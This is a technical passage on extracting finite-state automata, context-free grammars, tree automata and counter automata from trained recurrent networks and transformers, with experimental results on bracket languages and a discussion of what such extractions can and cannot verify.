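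The bounds also describe an ideal learner that sees every string up to the required length and finds a program of limited size that fits them all. Gradient descent on a sample is not guaranteed to find such a program, and the negative result for higher precision also applies to gradient descent.

### The context window as a limit

A maximum input length makes a transformer finite-state even if its precision is unlimited and its position encodings never repeat. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of V tokens and computes each prediction from only the last K tokens. Each string of up to K tokens can then serve as a state of an automaton. Reading a token adds it to the end of the string and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one. The automaton has 1 + V + V² + ... + Vᴷ states, or approximately Vᴷ when V is large. With V = 100,000, that is about 10⁴⁰ states for K = 8 and about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ for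 K = 100,000.

Every model with a fixed window is therefore a finite-state machine. The undecidability results for recurrent networks and C-RASP do not apply to such models, because those results depend on inputs of unlimited length. When V and K are small, describing the model as a finite-state machine is also practical, because one can run the network on every possible input.

For a language model, however, the automaton explains almost nothing. Its states and transitions depend only on V and K, so they are the same for every model with that vocabulary and window, trained or untrained. Only the outputs attached to the states are specific to a particular model, and they are a list of its answers to every possible input. Verifying the automaton would mean checking the whole list, and 10⁴⁰ entries would take about 3 × 10²³ years at a billion entries per second. If K doubles from 8 to 16, the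 number of states rises to 10⁸⁰, and the old list has no answers for the new inputs.

The smallest automaton can be much smaller than Vᴷ, because many inputs may have the same effect on what follows. If a network counts one type of bracket perfectly and never receives more than 1,000 symbols, the 502-state DFA mentioned earlier matches it exactly. With two types of bracket, the smallest such DFA has 2⁵⁰¹ states, about 6.5 × 10¹⁵⁰. So for the same context window, the automaton may be small enough to extract or too large to write down, depending on what the network has learned.

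We can conclude more from fixed precision when we also have a theorem about structure. For a transformer without position encodings, the partial order on states rules out some types of behaviour, such as alternating forever between accepting and rejecting, so we don't have to list the states to exclude them. The context window has no comparable effect, but it does limit the inputs on which a shorter description has to be correct. If a five-line counting program agrees with a network on every input that fits in the window, a proof about the program's behaviour applies to the network on every input it can receive. Showing that they agree still requires analysing the network, because all but the smallest windows allow too many inputs to test.

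## Recovering a grammar from the sequence of growing automata

When L* runs on a network that counts or nests, the automata it proposes often grow in a regular way, for example by one level of brackets per round. The earlier sections mostly dealt with the last automaton in such a sequence. Yellin and Weiss (2021) use the whole sequence as data in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They look for the rule that turns each automaton into the next and rewrite it as a *context-free grammar*, a set of replacement rules like those that generate Dyck-k. A few such rules can describe nesting of any depth.

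### Patterns and rules

The building blocks are *patterns*, small DFAs that each have a single exit state instead of a set of accepting states. If a pattern's initial and exit states are the same, the pattern is *circular*. Otherwise, no transition enters the initial state or leaves the exit state. Merging the exit state of one non-circular pattern with the initial state of another composes the two, and the merged state is their *join state*. Also merging the first pattern's initial state with the second's exit state makes the composition circular.

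For aⁿbⁿ, one pattern accepts a and another accepts b. Their composition accepts ab, and this is the first automaton. A single rule then inserts another ab at the join state of the ab added last:

| Automaton | New transitions | Strings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0 –a→ 1, 1 –b→ 2 | ab |
| A₂ | 1 –a→ 3, 3 –b→ 4, 4 –b→ 2 | ab, aabb |
| A₃ | 3 –a→ 5, 5 –b→ 6, 6 –b→ 4 | ab, aabb, aaabbb |

In A₂, the inserted ab runs from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. One b must still follow, so the rule gives state 4 a copy of state 1's b-transition. Merging state 4 with state 1 would also allow that b, but it would create a loop that makes the automaton accept aababb.

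The inference algorithm recovers the grammar's rules by comparing each automaton with the next. It follows A₁ and A₂ from their initial states and finds that states 3 and 4 are new in A₂. State 1 is the only old state with a new outgoing transition, so the inserted pattern starts there. No new transition returns to state 1, so the pattern is not circular. States 1 and 4 both have a b-transition to state 2, so state 4 is the pattern's exit and its b-transition is a copy of state 1's. The remaining path, from 1 to 3 to 4, is the pattern ab. State 1 divides the original ab into a and b, so the rule is "insert another ab between the a and the b of an ab". Comparing A₂ with A₃ gives the same rule.

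Each rule then becomes a grammar production. If a pattern P consists of P₁ followed by P₂, and the rule inserts P₃ between them, the production is P → P₁P₃P₂. Together with the initial pattern, this gives S → P, P → ab and P → aPb, which generate exactly aⁿbⁿ for n ≥ 1.

For brackets, the inserted pattern is circular, because "()" can occur any number of times at the same depth. Each insertion adds one state and one level of nesting, as in the hypotheses of the earlier trace. For two types of bracket, the conversion produces 10 grammar symbols and 12 productions, although one symbol and four productions would be enough. The extra symbols are necessary if the language restricts which brackets can be nested in which, for example by requiring the two types to alternate, as in ([([])]).

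Yellin and Weiss prove that if a minimal set of rules generates a sequence of automata, that set is unique, and their algorithm finds it. But such rules can't describe every context-free language. For example, they can describe aⁿbⁿ but not aⁿxbⁿ. An insertion leaves everything before and after the join state unchanged, so if the x comes before the join state, the number of a's before the x can't grow, and if the x comes after it, the number of b's after the x can't grow.

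### Fifteen languages

In practice, L* produces less regular sequences. The first few hypotheses are often wrong, like the bracket hypothesis that accepted "))", so the grammar-recovery algorithm determines the initial pattern last, from the final automaton. A long counterexample can trigger several insertions at once, which the algorithm can separate only in some cases. Network errors and arbitrary choices in L* also insert patterns that belong to no rule. Yellin and Weiss therefore count how often each pattern appears as the new piece between two consecutive automata, and discard any that appears fewer than twice.

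Yellin and Weiss tested the method on 15 languages. For each, they drew 10,000 valid strings from a probabilistic grammar and trained a two-layer LSTM with a hidden size of 10 to predict the next symbol. They turned the network into an acceptor with a probability threshold, as Hewitt and colleagues had done, and then ran L* on it for up to 1,000 seconds. In some cases the approximate teacher accepted a hypothesis too early, so they refined the teacher's first split or sampled strings from the network to find another counterexample.

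The table shows the number of automata in each sequence, the votes for the patterns the algorithm kept, and the verdict from comparing the extracted grammar with the original by hand.

| Language | Automata | Votes | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. aⁿbⁿ | 18 | 16 | correct |
| 2. (a or b)ⁿ(c or d)ⁿ | 16 | 14 | correct |
| 3. (ab or cd)ⁿ(ef or gh)ⁿ | 14 | 2–4 | incorrect |
| 4. (ab)ⁿ(cd)ⁿ | 8 | 5 | correct |
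| 5. (abc)ⁿ(def)ⁿ | 10 | 7 | correct |
| 6. (ab or c)ⁿ(de or f)ⁿ | 22 | 3–16 | incorrect |
| 7. Brackets, 2 types | 24 | 11 | correct |
| 8. Brackets, 3 types | 22 | 2–9 | partly correct |
| 9. Brackets, 4 types | 30 | 5–8 | correct |
| 10. abcde opens, vwxyz closes | 6 | 3 | correct |
| 11. ab or c opens, de or f closes | 24 | 5–12 | incorrect |
| 12. Two types that alternate | 28 | 13 | correct |
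| 13. Brackets, 1 type, with a, b, c anywhere | 9 | 2 | correct |
| 14. Brackets, 2 types, with a, b, c anywhere | 17 | 5–7 | correct |
| 15. Brackets, 1 type, with d or abc anywhere | 13 | 3–6 | incorrect |

Ten grammars were correct, one was partly correct and four were incorrect. The grammar-recovery algorithm failed on languages 3, 6 and 11 because L* added the alternatives within a delimiter in separate rounds. For language 3, ef appeared in the seventh automaton and gh only in the eighth, and the algorithm could not combine the two steps into one rule. Another counterexample for this language added almost 30 states at once, and the algorithm could infer nothing useful from them. Language 2 also has alternatives, but these are single letters and caused no problem.

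With three types of bracket, some combinations occurred too rarely in the sequence, so the grammar lacked a few productions. It also contained one incorrect production, from a wrong pattern that had appeared twice. A threshold of three votes removed this error, but it would also have discarded the correct rule for language 13, because the only pattern for that language had just two votes.

The ten successes include languages 13 and 14. The original algorithm failed on both, and Yellin and Weiss then added a technique to handle the kind of simultaneous insertion that had caused the failures. Each result comes from one network and one sequence of automata, so the table does not show how much the outcome depends on the random start.

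### The network's language or the intended one

A network can fail on aⁿbⁿ for large n even though the grammar extracted from it is correct for every n. The 2018 LSTM accepted aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ instead of aⁿbⁿ when n exceeded 256. L* would time out long before that point, so the grammar inferred from its first few automata would wrongly imply that the network accepts only strings with equally many a's and b's.

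Yellin and Weiss intend the grammar to extend what the network has learned to unlimited depth, partly so that the grammar can help the network classify deeply nested strings. They cite several studies which conclude that LSTMs approximate bracket languages statistically instead of learning the rule. Extrapolation makes the method useful for recovering the intended language from a network that has learned it only for short strings.

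The same extrapolation is a problem for verification, and voting makes it worse. In the bracket experiment, one counterexample was an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted. Voting would discard the patterns from that counterexample if they never recurred. The algorithm could then return a perfect bracket grammar even though the sequence contained proof that the network was faulty.

Language 15 shows the opposite problem. Its automata always required a d between each pair of brackets, and the inferred grammar kept this requirement. Yellin and Weiss count the grammar as incorrect. It is incorrect for the intended language, and it also failed to balance the brackets. But they do not say whether the network required the d. If it did, the grammar was right about the network on this point, and someone verifying the network would want to know that. Running the network on a few strings without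 a d would show whether it required the d.

A correct grammar can still help with verification if it is treated as a prediction of what the network accepts. It generates strings at depths that L* never reached, and the network can classify each in one run. For the LSTM of 2018, testing aⁿbⁿ for increasing n would find the first failure after about 257 strings. Near misses such as aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ need testing too, because a drifting counter wrongly accepts them. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* generalises from errors instead. It learns a DFA from the network, uses it to find short strings that violate a given property, and repeats parts of these strings to find the underlying fault.

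### Learning trees instead of strings

Another approach is to target a class of languages that already includes nesting, so that the learner doesn't have to extrapolate from DFAs. In a *visibly pushdown language*, each input symbol determines whether the machine adds to its stack, removes from it or leaves it alone. This class includes bracket languages but not palindromes, because the same letter would have to add to the stack in the first half of a palindrome and remove from it in the second. The restriction also makes the extracted grammars easier to check, because inclusion between two visibly pushdown languages over the same alphabet is decidable, unlike inclusion between context-free languages in general.

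In *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021), Barbot, Bollig and colleagues learn such languages by turning strings into trees. An opening bracket becomes a node with two children. The left child holds whatever is inside the brackets, and the right child is the matching closing bracket, which has whatever follows as its only child. With a as the opening bracket, b as the closing one and □ for the empty string, aabb becomes

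a(a(□, b(□)), b(□))

A *tree automaton* works from the leaves to the root and gives each node a state that depends on its symbol and its children's states. Two states are enough for balanced brackets, W for a balanced string and C for a closing bracket followed by a balanced string:

- □ gets W.
- b gets C if its child has W.
- a gets W if its left child has W and its right child has C.

The automaton accepts if the root has W. It needs no extra states for deeper nesting, because the shape of the tree already shows which brackets match. The tree version of L* terminates here because it has only finitely many classes to tell apart. The resulting grammar has two rules, S → ε and S → aSbS.

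For the algorithm to terminate, the user has to specify which symbols open and close, the balanced strings that the network accepts must form a visibly pushdown language, and the equivalence queries must be answered correctly. Barbot and colleagues answer these queries approximately, using random sampling and A*, a search method that explores the most promising candidates first. They ran the algorithm on recurrent networks from earlier work and report "good preliminary results". When asked, they said they had not yet compared it with algorithms that learn visibly pushdown automata directly and may need fewer queries.

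da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, point out that the A* search needs access to a recurrent network's state vectors. They replace it with random sampling of trees, which gives a PAC guarantee and also works for transformers. They also found a more serious limitation. If a tree does not encode a well-matched string in the required form, the learner records a rejection without running the network. It therefore cannot discover that the network accepts unbalanced strings. Even for a network that accepted every string of brackets, the learner would return the correct grammar for balanced brackets.

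The original kind of learner, which did not use the network's answers for unbalanced strings, missed many errors in a transformer trained on one type of bracket. It stopped after 136 membership queries with exactly the two-rule grammar. Of those queries, 78 were about unbalanced strings, and when da Silva and Yovine separately ran the transformer on them, it accepted 33. They then changed the learner to use the network's real answers for unbalanced strings. The new run made 12,001 such queries, and the transformer accepted the string in 9,535 of them, or 79%. Some had too many opening brackets and some had too many closing ones. The 79% is not an estimate of the transformer's error rate on random strings, because the learner chose the queries during its run and different trees can encode the same string. But a single accepted unbalanced string is enough to prove that the two-rule grammar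 does not describe this network.

The new learner's tree automaton had 53 states instead of 2. Its grammar had 259 rules, most unreachable or duplicated, and agreed with the two-rule grammar on the balanced strings tested. A visibly pushdown grammar of this kind can generate only well-matched strings, so the errors appear in the tree automaton but never in the grammar. This learner is guaranteed to finish only if some tree automaton describes everything the network accepts, including the unbalanced strings.

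Other work changes what information the learner needs in advance. Da Silva and Yovine describe V-Star, which adapts L* to infer the nesting structure of inputs such as JSON and XML. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (Muškardin and Burgstaller, 2025) presents PAPNI, which learns from a fixed sample of accepted and rejected strings instead of making queries, but still needs a specification of which symbols open and close nested structures.

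### Learning a counter

A language like Dyck-1 needs only a counter, not a full stack. In the simplest case, a *visibly one-counter automaton*, the input symbol alone determines whether the counter rises, falls or stays the same. Neider and Löding's algorithm for these automata also looks for repetition in a growing automaton, but unlike Yellin and Weiss's method, it comes with a theorem that the repetition must exist. *Learning Realtime One-Counter Automata* (Bruyère, Pérez and Staquet, 2021) builds on this algorithm.

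The infinite automaton for such a language has one state for each Nerode class of prefixes that can still lead to acceptance. Two prefixes in the same class have the same counter value, because some continuation completes both, and the counter must be zero at the end of each completed string. We can therefore arrange the states in levels by counter value. Each level has at most as many states as the counter automaton, and from some level on, the transitions between levels repeat with a fixed period. For Dyck-1, each level has one state, "(" leads up a level and ")" leads down one, and the pattern repeats from the start. A finite description of the repeating part is enough to construct the counter automaton.

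To find this part, the learner needs a *partial equivalence query*. The learner submits a DFA and a limit k, and the teacher checks whether the DFA accepts exactly those strings in the language whose counter value never exceeds k. An ordinary equivalence query then tests the complete counter automaton.

Bruyère and colleagues extend this to counter automata in which a symbol's effect also depends on the state and on whether the counter is at zero. The learner can no longer work out the count from the string, so they add a *counter value query*, which returns the count after a given prefix. The learner then always terminates, but may need exponential time and exponentially many queries. They tested it on random automata and on a program that validates JSON documents, not on a neural network.

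Later methods are more efficient. Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith (2024), in *Learning Real-Time One-Counter Automata Using Polynomially Many Queries*, look for the smallest automaton whose counter always agrees with the target's. No polynomial-time algorithm can find it unless P = NP, so they use a SAT solver, which searches for solutions to logical formulas. Their tests also used random automata. Judging by its title, *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (2025) improves on this further by reducing the running time to polynomial.

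Using these learners on a trained network would require a teacher that can answer the additional queries. An LSTM's memory cell could supply a counter value, but after a few hundred steps that value may no longer be close to the right whole number. For a transformer that counts by averaging, the teacher would have to reconstruct the count from the averages. Partial equivalence queries are also difficult, because infinitely many strings stay below a given count and testing can cover only some of them.

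Even with perfect answers, the automaton could be large. The earlier network's counter adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b. In exact arithmetic, a one-counter automaton can recognise this network's language with about 200 states, 100 for the a's and 100 for the b's, by keeping the whole units in its counter and the hundredths in its states. If the two steps were 24-bit fractions, there could be up to 2²⁴ remainders, so the automaton could need more than 30 million states. The three-production grammar for aⁿbⁿ is far shorter, but it stops matching the network with steps of 0.99 and 0.98 at n = 49.
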